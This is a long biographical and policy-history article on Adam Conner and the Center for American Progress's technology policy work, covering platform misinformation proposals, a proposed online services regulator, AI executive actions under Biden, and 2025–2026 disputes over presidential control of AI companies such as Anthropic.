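# Adam Conner and technology policy at the Center for American Progress

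## From Facebook's Washington office to platform regulation, 2007–2022

Adam Conner is an American technology policy specialist. He opened Facebook's Washington office in 2007 and later became the first vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress (CAP). There he worked first on social media and, from 2023, on artificial intelligence. In both periods he addressed how far the public can rely on technology companies to restrain themselves, and who should have the power to restrain them when they don't.

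CAP is a progressive policy research and advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C. Its sister organisation, the Center for American Progress Action Fund (CAP Action), does political advocacy. The two share some staff, including Adam Conner, who has the same title at both, according to CAP Action's page on him. CAP's technology policy team publishes reports, holds public events and comments on proposals from federal agencies. The team also works in coalitions. CAP co-chairs Change the Terms, which campaigns against online hate, and takes part in #YaBastaFacebook, which presses Facebook over gaps in its moderation of Spanish-language posts.

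### From campaigns to Facebook

Conner worked on Democratic campaigns before he entered the technology industry. As a student at George Washington University, he took a semester off to work for John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign. He then joined Mark Warner, the former governor of Virginia, whose bid for the 2008 nomination ended before 2007. George Washington University's *Adam Conner* page lists Conner's post as deputy director of online communications. Conner also directed online communications for the House Committee on Rules.

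Conner was Facebook's first Washington employee and, for two years, its only one there, working largely from his living room. *Finding a future in Facebook* (2012), a profile in George Washington University's student newspaper, The GW Hatchet, makes his job look more like teaching than lobbying. He persuaded members of Congress and federal agencies to open accounts, then trained them to use the site well without breaking campaign, privacy and finance laws. He also directed the company's election efforts, according to *Adam Conner*, his Center for American Progress biography.

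Conner's title was manager of public policy for the Washington office's politics and government team, and he advised Barack Obama's re-election campaign on how to use Facebook's resources. The student newspaper first called him Facebook's chief lobbyist and reported that he was giving Obama's team campaign advice, then corrected both points. He had registered as a lobbyist in recent years but was not registered in 2012. Influence Explorer's *Registration* (2009) records one such filing, in which Facebook listed him as a lobbyist on a single subject, internet privacy, effective May 8, 2009.

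Conner founded the office but did not go on running it. *White House staffer to join Facebook's D.C. office* (Corbin, 2010) reported that by June 2010 Tim Sparapani led the Washington staff and directed the company's relations with Congress and the agencies, and that a fifth employee was about to arrive. *Congress Should Focus on Tech Regulation, Said Former Tech Industry Lobbyist* (Broadband Breakfast, 2023) correctly calls Conner a former lobbyist, but lobbying was only part of his work at Facebook.

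Conner spent seven years on Facebook's privacy and public policy team. He was then vice president of politics at Brigade, a civic engagement platform co-founded by Sean Parker. After Brigade, he became the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging company, where he handled relations with federal, state and local government. In spring 2018 he held a fellowship at Harvard's Institute of Politics and led a study group on how large technology companies were affecting elections and democracy.

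### The move to CAP, and the question of independence

CAP appointed Conner in about 2019. In *The Case for a Progressive Vision on Tech Policy*, an op-ed published in Morning Consult on the day of the announcement, he wrote that the Facebook office had opened twelve years earlier, and by April 3, 2020 his name was on a CAP plan for ending the coronavirus crisis. He admitted in the op-ed that few of the people he trained in Washington cared about the larger questions that the growth of technology companies might raise, "and we were happy to let those questions go unanswered." After 2016, he wrote, nobody who had pioneered politics on social media could avoid reexamining technology's part in events. He also blamed the federal government, which he said had understood the companies' influence no better than their own early staff and was falling further behind every day.

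Conner's career in the industry could either help or compromise him as a policy adviser. Neera Tanden, then president of the Center for American Progress, made the favourable case when CAP announced his appointment, saying that more than a decade close to the industry had taught him how it needed to change. A more practical version of that argument is that companies often tell regulators their systems are too complicated to regulate, and it takes someone who has worked inside such a company to judge when that is true.

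The objection to Conner's background is that people who have spent years defending a company tend to keep its view of the world, along with friends who still work there. In 2009 he was registered to lobby for Facebook on privacy, an issue over which critics later attacked the company. His published positions partly answer the objection. In their 2021 report on online services, Conner and Erin Simpson, a colleague on CAP's technology team, accuse Facebook of turning from protecting privacy to exploiting it once it had a monopoly, and they use Facebook and Instagram as their main example of why existing law falls short. They also warn of industry capture, in which policymakers come under the undue influence of the companies they oversee. A subtler bias, which would be harder to detect, is that an insider may put too much faith in product design as a remedy. The two 2020 reports do address their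 recommendations to the companies themselves, though the first also calls for regulation.

CAP's funding raises the same doubt about the institution. *How To Regulate Tech* (Simpson and Conner, 2021) includes a notice that CAP's positions are independent and that a full list of its supporters is on its website. The notice does not show which technology companies, if any, give to CAP, because it names no donors, and a think tank's statement about its own independence is weak evidence. A technology company's gift would matter most if CAP criticized that company less than others, but the 2021 report strongly criticizes Facebook, Google and Amazon alike.

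### Slowing viral posts, 2020

Conner's first large proposals on platforms responded to the pandemic. On August 18, 2020, the Center for American Progress published his and Simpson's *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*. They argued that false information about the virus, whether spread deliberately (disinformation) or not (misinformation), had confused the public, complicated the health response and contributed to deaths. They traced much of the problem to product design. Platforms sell more advertising when people stay longer, so their designers remove obstacles to sharing and their algorithms promote the posts that draw the most reaction, while moderators act only afterwards, if at all. Simpson and Conner cited a Reuters Institute sample of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, of which 59 per cent were still up on Twitter and 27 per cent on YouTube, while on Facebook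 24 per cent remained without a warning label.

Simpson and Conner proposed restoring some friction. Their best-known proposal was the "virality circuit breaker", an idea from Ellen Goodman, an information policy scholar, who had compared social media with stock exchanges, which halt trading in a volatile market so that investors have time to absorb the news. A platform would first study its records of past viral falsehoods to find what they had in common. When a new post about the coronavirus spread fast and fitted the pattern, the software would stop recommending it in news feeds and trending lists. Users could still post it and send it to one another, with a notice that nobody had yet checked it, and reviewers would move it to the front of their queue. It is not quite clear which posts would trigger the pause. In their summary, Simpson and Conner limit it to posts with markers of misinformation,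 but they later suggest that any fast-growing post about the coronavirus could trigger it, which would also affect a good deal of true news.

Simpson and Conner also proposed that software scan drafts for coronavirus topics and offer writers reliable sources before publication. Followers of an account that repeatedly shared falsehoods would have to actively choose whether to keep following it. Messaging services would limit forwarding, as WhatsApp had done. It reported a 70 per cent fall in highly forwarded messages after it restricted users to passing them on to one chat at a time. "There are far worse things online than a little user friction," Conner said when the Center for American Progress released the report. He and Simpson recognised that their proposed warnings might cast doubt on accurate posts or wear people out, so they asked platforms to test combinations and let outside researchers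 study the results.

Two months later they applied the approach to the presidential election. The Center for American Progress' *Results Not Found* (2020) covers the weeks between the close of the polls and the inauguration, when a slow count of postal votes would leave room for false claims of victory, attacks on the legitimacy of the result and calls to violence. They argue that platforms should be strict in this period because taking down a post after voting has ended can't influence anyone's vote, so the usual worry about platforms meddling in a campaign is much weaker.

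The authors therefore recommended that platforms remove posts that baselessly attack the election's legitimacy. They thought labels would be inadequate, because people who want to sow doubt do not need to persuade anyone with facts, and a candidate can cite a label as proof of unfair treatment. If companies were unwilling to remove such posts, the next best option was to reduce their amplification and cover them with a screen that readers must click through. The weakest option was a bold label that plainly contests the claim. To judge claims of victory, platforms would consider first the official count, then the calls of professional election desks with which they had partnered, and then whether a majority of major news organisations had named a winner. The news organisations' calls would be enough where a candidate was far ahead, but platforms would need all three in close states.

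To curb violence, they proposed "shutoff switches" that would let a company immediately suspend features such as group recommendations. They also proposed a short delay for manual review of posts from accounts that had very large audiences and had been sanctioned for election misinformation, and asked platforms to act on calls to violence made elsewhere. Similarly, Change the Terms had long held that a company's terms of service should let it close the account of anyone who uses the service to organise hateful activity, even if that activity happens off the site.

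Simpson and Conner wanted the platforms to agree on common standards for election results, drawing on a model that the legal scholar Evelyn Douek had already criticized. She had warned of "content cartels", in which companies jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight. The two acknowledged her concern but maintained that transparent standards which allow action are better than the status quo. This reply is thin, because users can learn the rule from a published standard but have nobody to complain to when several companies apply it wrongly together. Simpson and Conner's 2021 report partly addresses this by proposing outside audits of whether platforms do what they claim.

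In the week of CAP's August report, the journalist Casey Newton reported that Facebook was piloting a circuit breaker similar to CAP's. Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a ‘virality circuit breaker’ to stop misinformation* discussed the pilot alongside CAP's recommendation. CAP can claim little of the credit, because Facebook had evidently been working on its own version before CAP published, and Goodman pointed out in Slate's *How social media platforms could flatten the curve of dangerous misinformation* that she had proposed such a tool earlier.

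Facebook first used the tool prominently in October 2020, when it limited the distribution of a New York Post story about corruption allegations involving Joe Biden's family while fact-checkers looked into the story. Roberts (2020), in *Facebook’s new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*, welcomed the step but doubted that it would become routine, because slowing posts reduces engagement and advertising revenue. A company spokesperson gave him no figures on how often Facebook used the tool and did not explain why it had failed to slow four false election stories then circulating widely.

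Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, later stopped demoting posts in the United States while it waited for fact-checkers. Zuckerberg (2024) wrote in a letter that the FBI had warned the company of a possible Russian operation concerning the Bidens, that the reporting had turned out not to be Russian disinformation, and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story." In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The decision took away the reviewers on whom the CAP design depended, and the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) was still citing it in an August 2026 letter on election integrity.

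The case is a very strong example for free-speech critics. Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, who supported circuit breakers, had told Roberts that they take away amplification but not the right to post. That is a fairly good answer to the charge of censorship, but circuit breakers can still be used in error, and a news story that loses its reach for a few days shortly before an election may never get it back. By Zuckerberg's account, however, the trigger in this case was a government warning, not the tested indicators, open to outside researchers, that Simpson and Conner had asked for. The two called for viral circuit breakers again in a Center for American Progress brief on the 2022 midterm elections, written with Ashleigh Maciolek.

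### A regulator for online services, 2021

Everything in the 2020 reports depended on companies choosing to act, often in ways that would reduce their revenue. The report of November 16, 2021 starts from the assumption that they won't. In the executive summary, *A Technology Policy Framework for Online Services Regulation*, Simpson and Conner (2021) present strong regulatory powers as a necessary complement to antitrust enforcement.

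The Center for American Progress's *How To Regulate Tech* sorts the harms into four groups. Economic harm includes the treatment of rivals and small businesses. Amazon, for example, cut its nappy prices by more than 30 per cent, undercutting Diapers.com until the smaller firm had to sell. On privacy, the paper cites an analysis of phone apps whose location trackers updated more than 14,000 times a day. Consumer harm covers fraud and "dark patterns", designs that trick people into giving up money or data. Civil rights harm includes algorithms that reproduce discrimination in hiring, credit and housing.

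Existing law deals with most of this late or not at all. Antitrust cases take years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had about 1,160 full-time employees to cover most of the economy, and only 40 of them worked on data protection. Simpson and Conner use Facebook as an example. If the FTC won its lawsuit and forced the company to give up Instagram and WhatsApp, Facebook's main site would carry on much as before. An independent Instagram could copy Facebook's practices and would probably be too small to be covered by the antitrust bills then before Congress.

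They wanted rules that apply before harm occurs. Congress would ban known abuses and set broader prohibitions, and a specialist regulator would turn these into detailed rules as technology changed. For instance, if Congress banned the sale of biometric data and data-extractive practices in general, the regulator could then forbid companies from collecting people's photos without permission to build a facial recognition service. It could also require providers to show, before deployment, that their machine-learning systems do not disadvantage protected groups. The obligations would differ by tier.

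| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Online infrastructure | Web hosts, cloud services and similar businesses that opt in and win approval | Serve all lawful customers on equal terms; meet security and other public-interest standards; in return, receive their own protection from liability |
| General online services | Every other online service, whatever its size | Avoid anti-competitive, data-extractive, deceptive and discriminatory practices; follow the regulator's detailed rules |
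| Gatekeepers | Very powerful services that pass a separate test | Obey the general rules and, in addition, limits on favouring their own products, on bundling and on price discrimination |

A company would count as a gatekeeper if it met three of four conditions. The first is economic size, with thresholds of $9 billion in annual American revenue and $90 billion in market value. The second is market power, shown by a market share above 30 per cent or a Tobin's Q that stays above 2. Tobin's Q is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. In a competitive market, high values attract new entrants until the ratio falls towards 1, so a company that investors persistently value at more than twice its assets is probably earning monopoly profits. Software firms have few physical assets, which would inflate the ratio, so Simpson and Conner prefer a version that includes intangible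 capital. The third condition is the company's position as an intermediary, for example having 30 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the United States. The fourth is durability over three years. Simpson and Conner offered the figures as illustrations for debate, and required only three of the four conditions because each has predictable exceptions.

The framework's most unusual provision would bar web hosts in the infrastructure tier from turning away customers over lawful content, however vile. It was meant for cases like Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network, from its servers after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The rationale is that hosts have only blunt tools and little of the due process that good moderation requires, so decisions about content belong with the services that users see. This provision is in some tension with CAP's role in Change the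 Terms, a coalition that urges internet companies to write the power to expel hateful users into their terms. The two positions are consistent only if the coalition's demand is read as applying to consumer-facing platforms.

One objection to a regulator with powers over those platforms is that government would end up controlling what people may say, which the First Amendment forbids. The Center for American Progress replies that the framework is not "a program of direct speech regulation." The regulator would target deceptive design, discrimination and abuse of market power, all of which American agencies have long policed, and would use its investigative powers to make evidence of harm public. This reply holds up for most of the report's examples but is less convincing for the proposed inquiries into how platform design spreads health misinformation, because officials would have to decide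 what counts as misinformation. Conner later disagreed with his former industry about Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Broadband Breakfast reported in March 2023 that he disputed the common industry view that any change to the law could only make the internet worse.

Small firms might also fear a regime that covers every online service, because large firms can more easily afford lawyers. Simpson and Conner responded with an analogy to food regulation, in which federal regulators watch industrial vegetable growers closely and leave home gardeners alone. Most rules would target particular markets, and the regulator would have to weigh the effect on innovation. This relies heavily on the regulator's judgement, and Simpson and Conner did not settle which agency that should be. They thought the FTC was a natural choice but badly understaffed.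 The Federal Communications Commission knew infrastructure better than consumer services, and an office inside the Commerce Department would be exposed to political pressure whenever the administration changed. A new agency would allow a fresh start. In the meantime, they wrote, the FTC could use its existing authorities to protect Americans online.

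## Proposals to regulate AI through executive action, 2023–2024

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress had not created the regulator that Simpson and Conner wanted. Within five months, Conner was asking the president to act. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Conner (2023) compared the moment with the arrival of social media, when companies brought a powerful technology to a society and government that were not ready for it. He did not want another period of self-regulation.

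Conner started with the president because the executive branch could move faster than Congress and agencies already held relevant powers. By his account, Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years, and if it did regulate AI, it would probably do so only once. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, meanwhile, had begun an initiative on algorithmic fairness, and the FTC had published advice on companies' claims about AI. Prominent technology leaders had just called for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. Conner thought commercial competition made a pause unlikely, and that it would be unhelpful without a plan of action.

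Conner mainly asked for an executive order that would make federal agencies apply the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to their own use of AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published the Blueprint in October 2022. It set out five non-binding principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Conner told Axios in *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023) that such an order would let the government live by its values when using AI.

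### What CAP asked for

Conner's proposed order had a dozen parts. A new White House council would coordinate AI policy and draft legislation. Agencies and their contractors would use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework to assess every AI tool they deployed, and would publish summaries of the assessments. The Commerce Department would study how to track the hardware needed to train large models, and the White House would prepare for job losses. Conner also wanted the National Security Council to work out what a president could lawfully do about a dangerous system, including "runaway artificial general intelligence". Two administrations had struggled to act against TikTok, and he expected similar trouble with a dangerous AI system built in the United States.

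Conner also wanted to amend President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which governs White House review of significant new rules and requires agencies to weigh their costs and benefits. Under his amendment, agencies would also have to state how each new rule would or would not apply to AI tools. If the Department of Health and Human Services proposed new civil rights protections for Medicare patients, for example, it would have to say whether they covered the AI that healthcare providers use. Companies would then find it harder to argue that a rule does not apply to AI because it does not mention AI. However, agencies would have to do an extra analysis for every rule, including many that have little to do with AI.

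CAP also proposed requiring agencies to identify the powers they already held and publish a plan within 90 days for using them to protect people from harm (Shahi and Conner 2023). Conner and Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy, signed the proposal on July 7 as part of CAP's response to the White House science office. CAP had good reason to want a deadline, because the first Trump administration had told agencies in 2019 and 2020 to review their authorities over AI, and only Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail.

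In the July response, Shahi and Conner also made many recommendations to Congress. They wanted a specialised AI regulator and government approval before companies could deploy the highest-risk applications. For dangerous systems, they suggested requiring technical "kill switches" or letting the president temporarily remove an AI system from interstate commerce. They asked Congress to delegate these powers in specific terms, because under the "major questions" doctrine the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic or political significance. This was sensible advice for new laws, but it also raised the question of whether existing laws, most of which Congress had written without AI in mind, were specific enough to support AI rules.

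Conner made these arguments to the administration in written submissions. *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner, 2023) restated them in August, and Conner signed further comments in December. His Center for American Progress biography mentions no testimony to Congress or a state legislature, although a short biography might well leave it out.

### What the Biden administration adopted

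President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set eight principles for federal policy and gave agencies detailed tasks with deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's agenda, followed with draft guidance on the government's own use of AI and issued the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024. M-24-10 listed 28 broad purposes, such as hiring decisions, for which OMB presumed that AI affects people's rights or safety. Agencies using AI for those purposes had to assess its impact, test it in real conditions, obtain an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it.

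| CAP's request in 2023 | What the administration did | Result by June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a White House council on AI | Biden created one | Adopted |
| Make the Blueprint binding on agencies' own use of AI | OMB required safeguards for uses that affect rights or safety | Partly adopted |
| Assess all AI tools of agencies and contractors under the NIST framework | OMB set minimum practices for agencies; the Labor Department gave contractors non-binding guidance on hiring | Partly adopted |
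| Have agencies publish plans for using existing authorities within 90 days | OMB confined its guidance to the government's own use of AI | Not adopted |
| Amend Executive Order 12866 to cover AI | No AI amendment; CAP asked again | Not adopted |
| Study ways to track models and computing hardware | Biden ordered companies to report large models and computing clusters | Exceeded |
| Work out the president's options against dangerous AI | Biden ordered a national security memorandum on AI; CAP still wanted an emergency plan | Partly adopted |
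| Prepare a national plan for job losses | Biden made support for workers one of the order's principles | Partly adopted |

The administration did the most to manage its own operations and gather information, and the least to regulate private companies' use of AI, which CAP wanted agencies to do.

Conner tried to close that gap while the guidance was still a draft. In the Center for American Progress (2023) comments of December 5, he praised the list of sensitive purposes and asked OMB to revive the inventory of authorities, again within 90 days. He objected that each agency's chief AI officer could decide alone that a listed system did not really affect rights or safety, or could waive the safeguards. He wanted a more senior official to be able to revisit those decisions and the agency to publish them. He also wanted agencies to stop using any system that failed any part of its impact assessment.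 Finally, he pointed out that Microsoft and Google were about to add generative AI to office software that nearly every agency had already bought, while the draft discussed buying generative AI only in the future tense.

Little of what the administration adopted can be credited to CAP alone. The Blueprint that CAP urged the government to follow was the White House's own document, and Alondra Nelson had led the work on it there before she became a fellow at CAP. By CAP's count, more than 63 civil rights organisations wanted the Blueprint made binding, and the government's own AI advisory committee had recommended that agencies use the NIST framework. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records 208 written submissions on the draft. CAP also submitted joint comments with Public Citizen, Public Knowledge (2023) and others, and CDT's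 *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) cites several organisations that made similar points about exemptions. Conner's report anticipated much of the order six months before it was issued, which is evidence of good judgement about what was feasible but not of influence.

### Further agency action, 2024

Since most agencies had not listed their own powers, the Center for American Progress set out to do it for some of them. In June 2024 it published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* with Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy organisation. The report, which Conner wrote with seven others, makes more than 80 recommendations, in chapters on the White House, the Labor Department, the Education Department, housing regulators and financial regulators. The reason for the report, according to Axios' *How agencies can regulate AI without new powers*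 (2024), was that Congress had stalled, so any real regulation in the near future would have to come from the executive branch.

Conner also co-wrote the first chapter, *The White House* (2024), with Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues. He co-wrote an accompanying fact sheet, *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* (2024), which collects the chapter's proposals. One proposal would extend the safeguards in M-24-10 to people and organisations that receive federal grants and loans. An agency awarding a grant would consider the risks of the applicant's AI alongside its finances and past performance, as far as the law authorising the grant allowed. Federal spending exceeds a quarter of national output, so conditions on it could reach much of the economy without a general AI law.

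The chapter revised the request on Executive Order 12866. Agencies would now write a brief assessment, for significant rules only, of how the rule might affect AI development and its risks and benefits. They would also consider whether regulated companies' use of AI could stop the rule from achieving its purpose. This improves on the 2023 version because agencies would be spared the work for minor rules and would consider a more useful question, since a rule can plainly apply to AI and still fail when companies automate the conduct it was meant to control.

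A bolder proposal concerned federal contractors, who employ one in five American workers. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act lets the president set policies that promote economy and efficiency in procurement. Shaw and colleagues wanted the council that writes procurement rules to require contractors to test automated management systems before using them, tell employees about them, and limit the work pace and quotas the systems impose. They argued that biased or stressful systems increase staff turnover and mistakes, which the government eventually pays for.

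Courts had treated similar reasoning unevenly. A federal court had upheld President George W. Bush's requirement that contractors check workers' immigration status electronically, but three appeals courts had blocked Biden's COVID-19 vaccination requirement for contractors. A Texas court had blocked a $15 minimum wage for contractors in three states, while another appeals court upheld it for seasonal recreation workers. Shaw and colleagues distinguished their proposal from the vaccination case by arguing that it would regulate employers rather than employees' conduct, which is a fair distinction. They answered the wage case by saying that AI rules would cost contractors much less. This argument is weaker, because limits on quotas and pace of work could also be expensive.

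### Old statutes and new technology

Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to impose reporting duties on AI companies. Congress passed the act during the Korean War and has since repeatedly widened its definition of national defence. Section 705 lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and an earlier order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department. Biden's order gave the department 90 days to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training activities and security, who possessed the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), and the results of expert tests for dangerous abilities. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on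 biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research group LawAI, the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024, before it published any proposed rule. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version when Biden left office.

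Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether this was legal. They argued that the Act exists to promote production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Shaw and colleagues replied that the text allows the president to demand whatever information is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. They thought this power extended further than Biden had used it and could cover models already on the market. LawAI also found the critics' legal arguments dubious, but raised a better one, that officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries and Biden had turned it into continuous peacetime reporting. Neither the breadth of the text nor CAP's reading of it really answers the question of how much supervision Congress meant to allow.

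CAP's suggestions on emergency powers stretched old law much further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to unusual threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. Shaw and colleagues proposed that officials explore whether it could reach an American company's model because the model was trained or ran on foreign-made chips. On that reading, a law about foreign threats would cover most advanced AI in the United States. The joint report states that its authors had not analysed the litigation risk of any recommendation. It also warned that the Supreme Court would probably limit or end *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The court ended it on June 28, 2024, which made every proposal that depended on a generous reading harder to defend. LawAI concluded that existing authorities could not support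 a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI.

The other common objection is that such rules slow innovation. In his December letter, Conner replied that OMB's guidance bound only the government, its contractors and its grantees, so such complaints "should be ignored". But contractors employ many people and the government spends a great deal, so the guidance reaches further than "only" suggests. Conner added that everyone would benefit if developers adopted the same safeguards elsewhere. Patrick Gaspard, then CAP's president, argued in *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans* that the right rules would improve innovation and competitiveness. That may be true, but his short statement includes no evidence, and Conner's letter includes no estimate of what compliance would cost.

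### The revocation of the Biden order

On October 30, 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action the order had set for its first year, more than one hundred in all. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Officials with no commitment to those actions could now decide which to keep, though the revocation did not cancel them all at once.

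A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and OMB can replace its own guidance, but an agency that wants to remove a final regulation normally has to go through a new rulemaking and defend its reasons in court. The binding rule for contractors would therefore have been among the hardest of CAP's proposals to undo, but by mid-2024 the administration had adopted only non-binding guidance in that area. The measures it did adopt, such as the council, the guidance and the reporting duty, were mostly ones that a new president could reverse quickly.

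CAP wanted legislation as well as executive action. The joint report called for new laws and described Congress's long inaction on technology policy as unsustainable. When a bipartisan task force reported on AI, Nelson said in *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the next Congress must act. Waiting for a statute would have meant no federal safeguards in the meantime, so it is hard to call the strategy of using executive action a mistake. However, it depended on Congress passing a law in time or the next administration being sympathetic.

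The statutes remained in force, including the emergency powers that Shaw and colleagues had wanted the White House to prepare to use, and were now available to a president whom CAP opposed. To limit misuse, the chapter had proposed that officials set criteria for an emergency in advance, seek a published legal opinion from the Justice Department and notify Congress and the public of any response. A later president could discard those safeguards as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

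## Presidential control over technology companies and AI models, 2025–2026

After Trump returned to office, Conner wrote less about how presidents should use existing authorities and more about how Trump was using them. He began with Trump's decision not to enforce a law Congress passed in 2024 that barred American companies from hosting or distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and it took effect on January 19, with fines that could total trillions of dollars. The next day Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days, and in April he added 75 more. Oracle continued to host the app, and Apple and Google returned it to their app stores on February 13.

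In *Public Companies Should Be Transparent* (Center for American Progress, 2025), Conner argued that Trump had no clear authority to extend the deadline and that the companies should tell investors about the risk. He also asked them to publish the private letters in which the attorney general had promised not to prosecute. He admitted that enforcement looked very unlikely, which weakens his argument, because a company's duty to disclose a risk depends on its likelihood as well as its size. But Akamai, which delivers web traffic for other companies, had disclosed this sort of risk in February, so disclosure was possible. In the letters, which were later made public, Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the companies that they were acting lawfully, though Reason pointed out that Trump or a later president could still prosecute them within five years. According to Lawfare, Trump issued four more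 such orders after the first, and the companies kept relying on his assurances even though these contradicted the text of the statute.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike the TikTok companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lost the president's favour. Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks, under contracts that restricted how the government could use it. The Defense Department wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up all of them except its two bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and for controlling fully autonomous weapons.

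Conner described the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job*, a March 2026 essay in The UnPopulist. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department reportedly threatened either to designate the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it keep supplying its models. Conner noted that these threats contradict each other, since the first implied that using the models endangered national security and the second that doing without them did. Carrying out the second threat would have meant commandeering an AI company under the same law that Biden used to collect reports from AI developers.

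On February 27 Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same afternoon and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The ban would have covered Amazon, whose cloud service hosts Claude. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The formal notice of March 3 covered only the department's own procurement contracts. Anthropic sued on March 9.

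Conner accepted that the department could legitimately refuse to let a supplier limit its lawful use of a product, but argued that it should then have cancelled the contract and bought elsewhere. He called contracts "at best a flawed approach" to restraining government, but without legislation they were the main restraint available. This is what he meant by saying that Anthropic was doing Congress's job. He wanted Congress to write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into two measures already due that year, the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the annual defence authorisation bill.

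Others had reached the same conclusion. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported a letter in which advocacy groups said Americans should not have to depend on a private company to defend their constitutional rights. A Lawfare article argued that the rules for military AI should not vary with a chief executive's ethics or a defense secretary's preferences. A Semafor columnist put more of the blame on Anthropic, which he thought had handled its relations with the administration badly, for example through Amodei's warnings about mass unemployment. That may help explain the hostility, but it is not a legal basis for a national security designation.

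Conner wrote that experts expected Anthropic to win in court, but so far it has won one case and lost another. The department had issued its two designations under different statutes, and Lawfare explained that Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling still stood.

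### The argument that Trump had created a licensing system

By the summer the administration was intervening in the release of AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress on August 6, Conner argued that developers now needed the government's approval to release frontier AI models, though no law required a licence. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their day.

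The events began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Trump expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He gave up little by doing so because, as Just Security observed, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invoked none.

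On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, even one inside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export control rules let the department confidentially inform a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Anthropic could not practicably enforce the requirement, so it shut off both models for everyone.

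The legal basis was doubtful. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also had to treat using a chatbot as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology, and the department had explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can extract some of the model's ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering compiled software, which is also possible, yet the export rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

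The government's reasons for the shutdown were about as unclear as its authority. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that officials had applied no formal test or agreed threshold. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

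OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. It had told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

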